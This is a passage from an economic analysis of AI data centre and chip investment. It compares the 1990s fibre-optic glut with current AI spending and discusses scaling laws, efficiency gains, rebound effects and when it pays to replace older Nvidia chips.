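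Competition neglect therefore explains at most part of the fibre boom, because companies also misjudged demand. But they could easily have underestimated supply too. New equipment let each strand of fibre carry far more data, which raised every network's potential capacity without any digging. Companies also swapped and leased space in one another's ducts, so anyone who counted only new trenches would have expected far fewer sellers. By Hogendorn's figures, such sharing accounted for more than 60 percent of the route miles that companies added between 1996 and 2001.

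Hogendorn concludes that only the swaps and leases were excessive. The routes that companies owned doubled in length, which he considers moderate. However, he measured route length, not the number of strands, so he could not have detected companies laying too much fibre along a sensible route. He also found some evidence that small companies expanded more when their rivals did. A company that ignored its rivals would not respond to them, so some of the overbuilding may have come from pre-emption instead.

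### How much of the fibre went to waste?

Estimates of the share of fibre that was "dark", or unused, depended on what analysts counted. Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 9 percent of fibre worldwide was in use, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that an estimated 95 percent of the cable companies had laid during the boom was dark, and Channel Futures (2001) put the figure at 80 percent for all American fibre. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that 10 percent of fibres carried traffic and that these used only 10 percent of their channels, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. By that estimate, the industry was using about 1 percent of the potential capacity.

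Laying dark fibre can make sense, though, because digging up a street is so expensive that it's worth adding spare strands while the trench is open. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* reports that the consultancy TeleChoice denied there was a widespread glut and said more than 63 percent of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. TeleChoice had an interest in the matter, because its main telecoms client, Williams Communications, was building one of the networks. It also thought the spare fibre could run out by 2004, but companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

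Prices are better evidence of a glut. Light Reading reported that the cost of leasing capacity on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70 percent in two years. Cheaper equipment would have lowered prices anyway, but the telecoms industry also had more than 60 bankruptcies, which suggests many networks could not earn back their cost.

Customers gained from the low prices. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that by 2003 bandwidth was cheap enough for companies to build businesses that used a lot of data and would have been uneconomic before, and that the spare fibre later supported cloud computing and online shopping. The industry needed about a decade to put the spare fibre to use. Society may have benefited overall even though the investors did not, but building the networks more slowly might have served most of the same customers for less money.

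Goswami notes that Britain's railway mania of the 1840s drew in a similar amount of capital to AI, relative to the size of the economy. Railway promoters needed an Act of Parliament for each line and had to submit their plans first, so promoters could learn of competing schemes. Investors still financed overlapping lines and lost heavily. Companies never built about a third of the approved mileage, but passengers and manufacturers used much of the rest for generations.

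### Where the comparison with AI fails

Demand for AI is growing about as fast as fibre builders wrongly believed internet traffic was growing. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, reports that the number of tokens Google processes rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about 18-fold a year. The need for chips has grown more slowly because each token has become cheaper to compute, but the growth is real and has lasted for two years. Developers can still fall into competition neglect when they are right about demand, as the shipowners of 1983 did.

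Chips also age much faster than fibre or railway track. Suppose an industry has 30 percent more chips than it needs, of evenly spread ages, and each lasts six years. If companies stopped buying, the surplus would be gone in less than a year and a half, even if demand didn't grow. A glut of chips could therefore end far sooner than the glut of fibre did, though chipmakers would sell almost nothing in the meantime. Later users would also inherit less, mainly the buildings and grid connections.

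Today's largest buyers are richer than the fibre companies were. Goswami compares OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta, with the telecoms companies that borrowed heavily and failed. Those four could survive a glut, but they could also afford to keep making the same mistake for longer.

There are also fewer hyperscalers than there were shipping companies. The average shipping company owned five ships, while five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power. Each has only four rivals of similar size to watch, and each is large enough to affect prices by building. Satya Nadella's remark about an "overbuild" in early 2025 suggests that Microsoft, at least, was paying attention to what others were building. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta could sell any capacity it didn't need, but he seemed to give less thought to whether its rivals might be selling too.

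Hyperscalers also publish their spending plans, which should make competition neglect less likely but may not prevent it. Shipowners had a complete list of ships on order, which Clarkson has compiled since 1996, and heavy ordering still predicted low returns between then and 2010. Capital expenditure is harder to interpret than a list of ships, because rivals can't tell from it how many chips a company will have or when those chips will get power. Published forecasts can also mislead. MacCarthy reports that Morgan Stanley predicts a shortage of data centres in 2028, but a company that builds in response should allow for rivals doing the same.

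### Duplicate requests for power

Companies that try to count their rivals' future data centres can get the number badly wrong. MacCarthy writes that developers sometimes ask utilities for more power than they will need, and that some file the same request with several utilities. People in the industry call the resulting projects "phantom" data centres.

Suppose ten developers each want one 200-megawatt site, and each applies to five utilities. The utilities receive requests for 10,000 megawatts, although the developers will use only 2,000. A utility that planned for every request in its queue would build power lines that nobody needs, and other customers might have to pay for them. A chipmaker that treated the total as demand would expand too much, and a cloud company that treated it as its rivals' future supply would build too little. But if the cloud company dismissed the whole queue,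 it would be back to competition neglect, because the developers will still use 2,000 megawatts.

Shortages make such requests more common. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang explained in a 1997 paper how rationing distorts orders. If a supplier fills only half of every order, a customer who needs 100 units has a reason to ask for 200. When supply improves, customers cancel the extra orders, and the supplier learns that demand was lower than it had seemed. A developer facing a long queue for power has a similar reason to apply in several places, which makes each of those queues longer.

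Utilities have begun to clear phantom projects from their waiting lists by imposing new requirements on applicants, according to MacCarthy, who doesn't say how many they have removed. He also cites the news site Heatmap, which counted $260 billion in data centre projects cancelled in 2026, and thinks some of this is a healthy shakeout. Cancelling a duplicate project doesn't reduce future supply, because the developer can still build elsewhere. A company that subtracted the full $260 billion from its rivals' plans would probably underestimate how much they would build.

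## Why developers seek more computing power even as efficiency improves

The explanations so far hold only if a developer with more chips can do something its rivals can't. That claim needs defending, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with much less computing each year.

### What the scaling laws measured

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its error, called loss, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. They advised developers to spend most of their extra computing on bigger models.

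Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers should instead increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but had used about the same amount of computing. They also fitted a formula for the loss L:

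L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text itself, which training cannot remove. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to two larger models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters.

| Training computing | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Loss above 1.69 |
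|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (6 × 10²³ operations) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 4 percent, and the next by less than 3.

Small improvements can still be valuable. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs. At 99.5 percent, it finishes 61 percent. Whether such a gain is worth ten times the computing depends on what customers will pay, which the scaling laws don't predict because they relate computing only to loss.

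### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. By spring 2025, larger pretraining runs seemed disappointing. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the models from the largest known runs, did not seem much better than models trained with far less computing. Developers may have been running out of good text. GPT-4.5 also probably had little effective reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

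Reinforcement learning gave developers another way to use computing power to make models more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. These comparisons are rough because the scores come from different test set-ups. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers turned to reinforcement learning at roughly the time growth sped up.

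This stage has diminishing returns too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports experiments using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, in which performance followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a ceiling. Some changes of method raised the ceiling, while others only let a model approach it sooner. A developer therefore can't make up for a poor method just by buying chips.

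Developers can also use more computing when a customer uses the model, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some models now keep improving well past the amount of computing per task used in training. With such a model, a company can reach a level of performance that never occurred in training by running more chips. *How Amazon, Google, Broadcom, and Anthropic Are Rewriting the Rules* cites MIT researchers who found that the price per token of frontier models falls five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running frontier-level models rises three- to eighteenfold, because better performance takes many more tokens.

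Progress in pretraining recovered in 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of measuring the loss on a small set of text from OpenAI's own code, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Even if the change is real, the losses alone don't show how much of it came from more computing and how much from better methods.

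### How much better methods have contributed

Jared Kaplan, who helped to discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 170 times what Chinchilla took. Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and also now at Anthropic, said outsiders generally overestimate the computing behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

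*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the count includes reinforcement learning. But Kaplan wrote "most", and Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing more slowly, at four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Better methods may therefore have contributed at least as much to AI progress as extra computing, although capital expenditure figures cover only the hardware.

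Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower gains. They combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data and tested the resulting models. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the computing needed 12-fold and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. However, they studied only pretraining, and their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶.

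Small runs may not benefit from much of the progress in efficiency. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many methods help little in small runs and more in large ones. In his invented example, a new model design saves 9 percent of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 75 percent in a run of 10²⁵. To the extent that real methods behave like this, a developer with more chips gains more from the same discovery.

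Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues the opposite in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She says the link between performance and the computing power used in training is uncertain and changing fast, so developers who rely on scale will miss better ways to make progress. She has pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier and has 22 times as many parameters. She also has a business interest in this view, since she co-founded Adaption Labs to develop alternatives to ever larger models.

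Those two models differ less in training computation than in size, because Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text. By the 6ND rule, training Llama 3 took about a fifth of Falcon's computing, although it has only about a twenty-second of the parameters. Meta released a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters at the same time, and it beat the smaller one. Hooker's comparison is good evidence that better methods can overtake an expensive model within months, but weaker evidence against using more computing with the best methods of the day.

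### Where the computing goes

If training a leading model takes so little computing, it is puzzling that developers want so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, Nvidia's main chip of the Hopper generation, at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days, for about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true time and cost may be several times higher, but the cost would still be small beside the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

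Most of that money went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI has compiled figures for earlier periods, including some for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic are less certain than the others because they rely on press reports of the company's projections.

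| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The final training of models that reach the public probably accounts for a small part of the computing used for research and training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training, and that final training runs took a minority of the $5 billion. Most of the rest paid for experiments. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and they have to test the promising ones at larger scale because a method that works in a small run may not work in a big one.

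Developers need computing power to find more efficient methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. Using AI as a researcher may make chips even scarcer, because when AI can write and run experiments, research depends less on people's time and more on the supply of chips. In one project on a safety problem, two people closed 23 percent of a performance gap in a week. Claude agents then closed 97 percent of it, using 800 hours and $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

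Kaplan likewise calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending fits that view. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A sceptic could reply that a company with plenty of chips will always find experiments to run. Spending figures don't show how much researchers learned from the additional experiments, and outsiders have few other data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing.

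Competition to build the best model directly accounts for less than half of the world's AI hardware, based on Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading laboratories inside Google and Meta together used at the end of 2025. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, which includes selling its own models to companies. Meta used about half of its computing in mid-2025 to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. But OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing every year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If the two biggest independent developers started with a fifth of the total and grew at OpenAI's pace while the total kept tripling, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years.

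### Why a saving does not shrink the budget

A developer that halves the computing needed for a model can build the same model with half the chips, or a better one with all of them. Its choice depends largely on its rivals. Forecasters often combine chips and methods into "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of AI's economic effects, uses this measure, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the measure leaves out data and treats a method as equally useful at every scale.

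In the Tullock contest for a fixed prize of 100, two firms each spent 25. Suppose a new method doubles the effective compute that a dollar buys, and market shares depend on effective compute. If both firms have the method, the doubling cancels out, and each firm's market share still equals its share of total spending. Customers get better models, but each firm still spends 25 on hardware.

Now suppose only one firm has the method. It could spend 12.5, match its rival's model and earn 37.5. But if it spends 23, it wins about 65 percent of the market and earns 42. Once its rival has adjusted, each firm spends about 22, and the one with the method takes two-thirds of the market. Total spending falls by only 11 percent, even though the method halves the computing that firm needs for a given model.

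Methods also spread more easily than hardware. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and anyone can study an open model, but a rival can't copy a data centre. A developer that expects others to learn its methods within months has reason to see its chips as the longer-lasting advantage.

Even a developer with no rivals would use efficiency gains to build a better model if that model brought in enough new revenue. It would cut its hardware budget if customers had no use for a better model, as might happen with transcription once it makes almost no mistakes. Any developer would also have less reason to use the freed chips for training if it had run out of useful data or reached the limit of its reinforcement learning method.

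Chip rental prices are a rough test of whether better methods replace hardware. If they did, rents should fall as methods improve. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects rents to rise when algorithms improve faster than the chip supply grows, presumably because each chip can then do more valuable work. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year. This increase is evidence against simple replacement, but fast-growing customer demand would have raised rents anyway.

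### The rebound effect

People often explain the same pattern with the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many more uses for cheaper power. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. It results from a lower price for an existing service, so it can occur without a rival or a better model.

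Suppose a new method halves the computing behind each AI answer, and the price halves too. The effect on total computing depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. Customers buy 2^ε times as many answers, so total computing changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1). The industry needs 41 percent more computing if ε is 1.5 and 29 percent less if ε is 0.5. Jevons's paradox therefore fails when customers already have nearly all the answers they want at the old price, or when sellers keep the saving as profit instead of cutting prices.

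In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) see a rebound, in which greater use offsets efficiency gains, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its efficient models. DeepSeek's popularity rose by 2,800 percent, and other developers moved to reasoning models, which may produce 800 tokens of reasoning before an 80-token reply. If energy per token falls by 90 percent but each reply takes about ten times as many tokens, the energy used per reply stays about the same.

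Neither observation separates a rebound from other causes. People may have tried DeepSeek because it was new and good as well as cheap, and some of them came from other services. OpenAI had also released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, before DeepSeek released its own. Longer reasoning mainly improves the answer, so it is an example of using savings to increase capability. Evidence of a rebound would be customers buying more of an unchanged service after its price fell, but few AI services stay unchanged long enough to measure this.

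### What happened after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model based on it, R1, on 20 January 2025. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. According to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, training V3 took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, while a comparable Llama model took Meta 30.8 million hours on H100s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules.

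DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, assuming it rented the GPUs for $2 an hour. Its technical report said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the reinforcement learning for R1. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. The $5.6 million was a reasonable estimate for one training run, but American capital budgets also cover computing for experiments, serving customers and future years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs over its history.

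On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered until then. Investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both led companies that investors were questioning. Nadella responded online, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" Amodei focused on capability instead, writing that V3 was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in costs, and that developers put such savings into smarter models because these are so valuable.

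Spending plans rose within weeks. On 29 January, Meta confirmed the $60–65 billion budget for 2025 that it had announced just before the crash. On 4 February, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Two days later, Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from $83.9 billion. All three spent more than they had planned.

DeepSeek's efficiency probably did not cause these increases, since companies prepare budgets over months and had already ordered many of the chips. The episode shows only that they didn't cut back after a large, public gain in efficiency. DeepSeek itself wanted more hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not a lack of money.

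### Rewards for size itself

Companies might also buy computing because size impresses people. Benchmark rankings may encourage these purchases, because more computing can sometimes raise a score. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computing. Companies that can afford to train many versions also have an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Hooker co-wrote, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4.

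Rankings can explain why developers publish results at the most expensive settings, but even a very expensive test uses only a tiny share of a large company's chips. Rankings can explain why developers build data centres only if a high rank attracts customers or staff, and in that case they are competing for something of real value.

Developers use computing power to recruit researchers. When Mark Zuckerberg was hiring for Meta's new AI laboratory in 2025, he promised researchers "industry-leading levels of compute", Epoch AI notes. Researchers have a practical reason to care, since a larger computing budget lets them run more experiments. Buying chips to attract researchers would be wasteful if a company then had no good use for them, but Anthropic appears to have plenty of use for its chips. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has called buying computing "the lifeblood of our business", and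 the company meets daily to ration it, according to *Anthropic is Winning*.

Investors have rewarded announcements measured in gigawatts. Shares in AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, rose about 24 percent on 6 October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of its chips. The rise may reflect only the expected sales. But OpenAI also received warrants, rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, which take effect in stages as it deploys more chips and as AMD's share price rises. The contract therefore rewards OpenAI for deploying more chips, whether or not it uses them well. Gigawatts are also a poor measure of capability, since they measure the electrical power a data centre draws, and newer chips do more computation per watt.

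xAI may have built more than it needed. Elon Musk promoted its Colossus data centre in Memphis as the most powerful AI training system in the world. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, together with part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year. xAI evidently valued those chips less than its rival did, so it may have built for prestige, or overestimated demand for its own models. It may also have planned all along to move to Colossus 2, which it was still expanding. The chips did not go to waste in any case, because a developer short of capacity took them over.

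The idea that executives order data centres mainly to look impressive is still a conjecture. Wherever a reward for size is documented, there is also an ordinary business reason for the same purchase. Companies also have reasons to advertise efficiency. About two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic said publicly that its training runs were smaller than most people thought. McCandlish said that publishing this would hurt the company only because competitors would learn from it.

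## When it pays to replace a working AI chip

A company that wants more computing power can run new chips alongside its old ones or replace the old ones. Whether replacing working chips is wasteful depends on where the old chips go next and what else the company could do with the electricity they use.

### What happens to old chips

Some chips fail. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, cites an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used GPUs last one or two years, or three at most. Other chips last much longer. Analysts at Alpine Macro say Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity, according to Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*

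An owner may also keep a working chip in use by moving it to easier work, such as answering simple questions instead of training new models, or by selling it or renting it out. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, noticed a rough order among users at Nvidia's conference that March. The most prominent sessions were about Blackwell, smaller AI companies mostly talked about Hopper chips, and scientists were still using the older A100.

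Scrapping a working chip is wasteful only if somebody would have paid more for its computing than it cost to run. Even if someone still makes good use of the old chip, buying the replacement can be wasteful, because the new chip may never earn back its price.

### The replacement rule

A company with spare power and space should keep a chip running as long as the chip's revenue exceeds the cost of its electricity and upkeep, whatever the company paid for it. Suppose one megawatt of old chips earns $10 million a year. The chips use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours in that time, which cost about $0.7 million at 8 cents each. Leaving upkeep aside, the price of computing could fall by 93 percent before switching them off made sense.

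Where power is scarce, the old chips also occupy a grid connection that new chips could use. The company should then replace them if the extra earnings from the same power will repay the cost of the new chips within their useful life. Suppose a megawatt of old chips earns $10 million a year. New chips using the same power cost $40 million, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a megawatt of training GPUs, and do three times the work. At unchanged prices they earn $30 million a year, and the extra $20 million a year repays their cost in two years, so the company should replace the old chips even if it bought them only last year.

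In this example, new chips that earn revenue for five years are worth buying only if they do at least 1.8 times the work of the old ones. If the company can sell the old chips for $10 million, 1.6 times is enough.

Installation can add a lot to the cost. Data centres designed for the H100 typically allow 35 to 45 kilowatts per rack, less than half of what a Blackwell rack can draw, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*. Suppose converting the data centre costs $11 million, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for building a megawatt of new capacity, and the old chips are off for a year. The total cost, including lost revenue, is then $61 million, and the company needs about three years to recover it.

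### When every company upgrades

The two-year payback assumes that the price of computing stays the same. If every company upgrades, supply triples. Suppose this halves the price. A megawatt of new chips would then earn $15 million a year and a megawatt of old ones $5 million, so the new chips would take four years to repay their cost. The table shows one company's five-year profit per megawatt, in millions of dollars, before electricity costs, which are the same in every case.

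| | Rivals keep their old chips | Rivals upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its old chips | 50 | 25 |
| The company upgrades | 110 | 35 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each company upgrades and makes $35 million instead of $50 million. The companies will be especially disappointed if they all made the mistake of competition neglect and planned on a two-year payback.

Customers gain more than the companies lose. Customers save $5 million a year on the computing they were already buying, or $25 million over five years, and they also get the extra computing. Each company is $15 million worse off.

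A steeper fall in price would make upgrading a mistake for the individual company too. If the price fell by two-thirds, the new chips would earn only $6.7 million a year more than the old ones and would take six years to repay their cost. Some companies would expect this and keep their old chips, so the price would not fall as far.

### How much better are new chips?

Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and its B200, GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell. Nvidia sells the GB200, the GB300 and Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs joined by fast links. Published gains from one generation to the next range from almost nothing to a hundredfold, largely because the gain depends on how quickly each user wants a reply.

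A chip serves many users at once. At each step it reads the model from memory and produces one token for each user, so adding users raises total output but slows everyone's replies. Suppose an old chip needs 20 milliseconds to read the model plus 0.1 milliseconds for each user, and a new chip needs half as long for both.

| Tokens per second for each user | Old chip's total output | New chip's total output | Ratio |
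|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 |
| 48 | 400 | 10,400 | 26 |

The new chip is only twice as fast in every respect, but its maker could truthfully advertise a 26-fold gain. The old chip couldn't serve any users at 50 tokens per second.

The most independent measurements come from SemiAnalysis, which tests chips itself. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes its comparison of Hopper with Blackwell. Its analysis of Rubin, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), instead relies on measurements by the neocloud CoreWeave. In the MLPerf tests, companies measure their own hardware under common rules. NVIDIA (2026) reported its training results in November, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives a provisional result for AI agents. Nvidia makes larger claims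 in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) and *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* (NVIDIA).

| Comparison | Task | Measure | Gain | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to B200 | Kimi K2.5 model, 30–90 tokens per second per user | Tokens per dollar | 2.7 to 2.95 times | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 to GB200 | 75 tokens per second per user | Output | Up to 55 times | SemiAnalysis |
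| Hopper to Blackwell | DeepSeek-R1 model | Tokens per megawatt | Up to 50 times | Nvidia's claim |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-R1, up to 100 tokens per second per user | Tokens per megawatt | About 2 times | CoreWeave (Rubin), SemiAnalysis (GB300) |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-R1, 200 tokens per second per user | Tokens per megawatt | About 4 times | CoreWeave (Rubin), SemiAnalysis (GB300) |
| GB300 to Rubin | Agents using Kimi K3, at least 50 tokens per second per user | Tokens per watt | 11 times | Nvidia, in MLPerf (provisional) |
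| GB300 to Rubin | Agents | Tokens per megawatt | Up to 30 times | Nvidia's claim |
| GB300 to Rubin | Training, seven tests | Speed per GPU | 1.4 to 2 times | Nvidia, in MLPerf |

The elevenfold gain probably arose because the old chip was near its speed limit. The GB300 system used 48 GPUs to answer 48 queries at once, while the Rubin system used 32 GPUs to answer 1,024.

For less demanding work, a new chip may bring no saving. Aigazine reports tests by Artificial Analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly small model, at 30 tokens per second. At current rental prices, several Hopper and newer Blackwell systems cost between $1.06 and $1.45 per million tokens, and the H100, a Hopper chip, was at the bottom of that range.

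In the one-megawatt example, doubling output is just enough to justify replacing the chips if the price of computing stays the same. If the price halves, the new chips have to do 2.6 times the work of the old ones. A company serving ordinary chat should therefore often keep its GB300s when Rubin arrives, while one selling very fast replies has a stronger case for replacing them.

Rubin's gains in training are smaller still once we count its cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, about 1.5 times the $2.36 for a GB300. On four of the seven training tests, Rubin was only 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast, so training on it would have been no cheaper. Its advantage should grow as engineers adapt their software. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, software alone raised performance by up to 1.6 times between two recent rounds of inference tests.

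### Why training needs the newest clusters

Developers may still want the newest chips for training because time matters as well as cost. In one MLPerf test, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 in 4.1 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8 minutes. A real training run can last months, and a developer that finishes in half the time may take the lead from its rivals.

Training also works better on large groups of matching chips. The chips exchange results after every step, so one slow chip or link holds up the rest. With good links, doubling the number of chips can nearly halve the training time. Koparkar reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut training time from 16 minutes to about four.

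In a 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, David Cahn reports industry experts' prediction that no company would ever train a frontier model in the same data centre twice, because by the time the first model was trained, the centre's chips would be outdated and the leading clusters would be larger. He asks what companies will do with clusters of 25,000 or 50,000 chips once everyone has clusters of 100,000.

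Developers can use many of their older chips for inference. A company can run separate copies of a model on separate servers, which don't need to communicate with each other. Alpine Macro's analysts point out that a company can often make up for slower chips by using more of them, although this requires spare power. They also say that better software has made Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Older clusters can also help with reinforcement learning, since much of that work is running a model to produce attempts at a task.

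The largest linked systems are not always the cheapest for inference. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems running the model Qwen3.5 at 200 tokens per second per user. A token cost 5.6 times as much on GB300 racks as on B200 servers for single requests, but half as much for long jobs by AI agents. Part of the difference comes from software, because the cheaper system in each test used 4-bit numbers and the more expensive one used 8-bit numbers.

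AI agents could leave less work for old chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents' long jobs now dominate inference traffic. An agent may have to keep a million tokens of earlier work in memory, and newer chips have more memory and read it faster. Rubin, for example, reads its memory 2.8 times as fast as the GB300. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and links as well as arithmetic speed.

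### Does Nvidia gain from making old chips obsolete?

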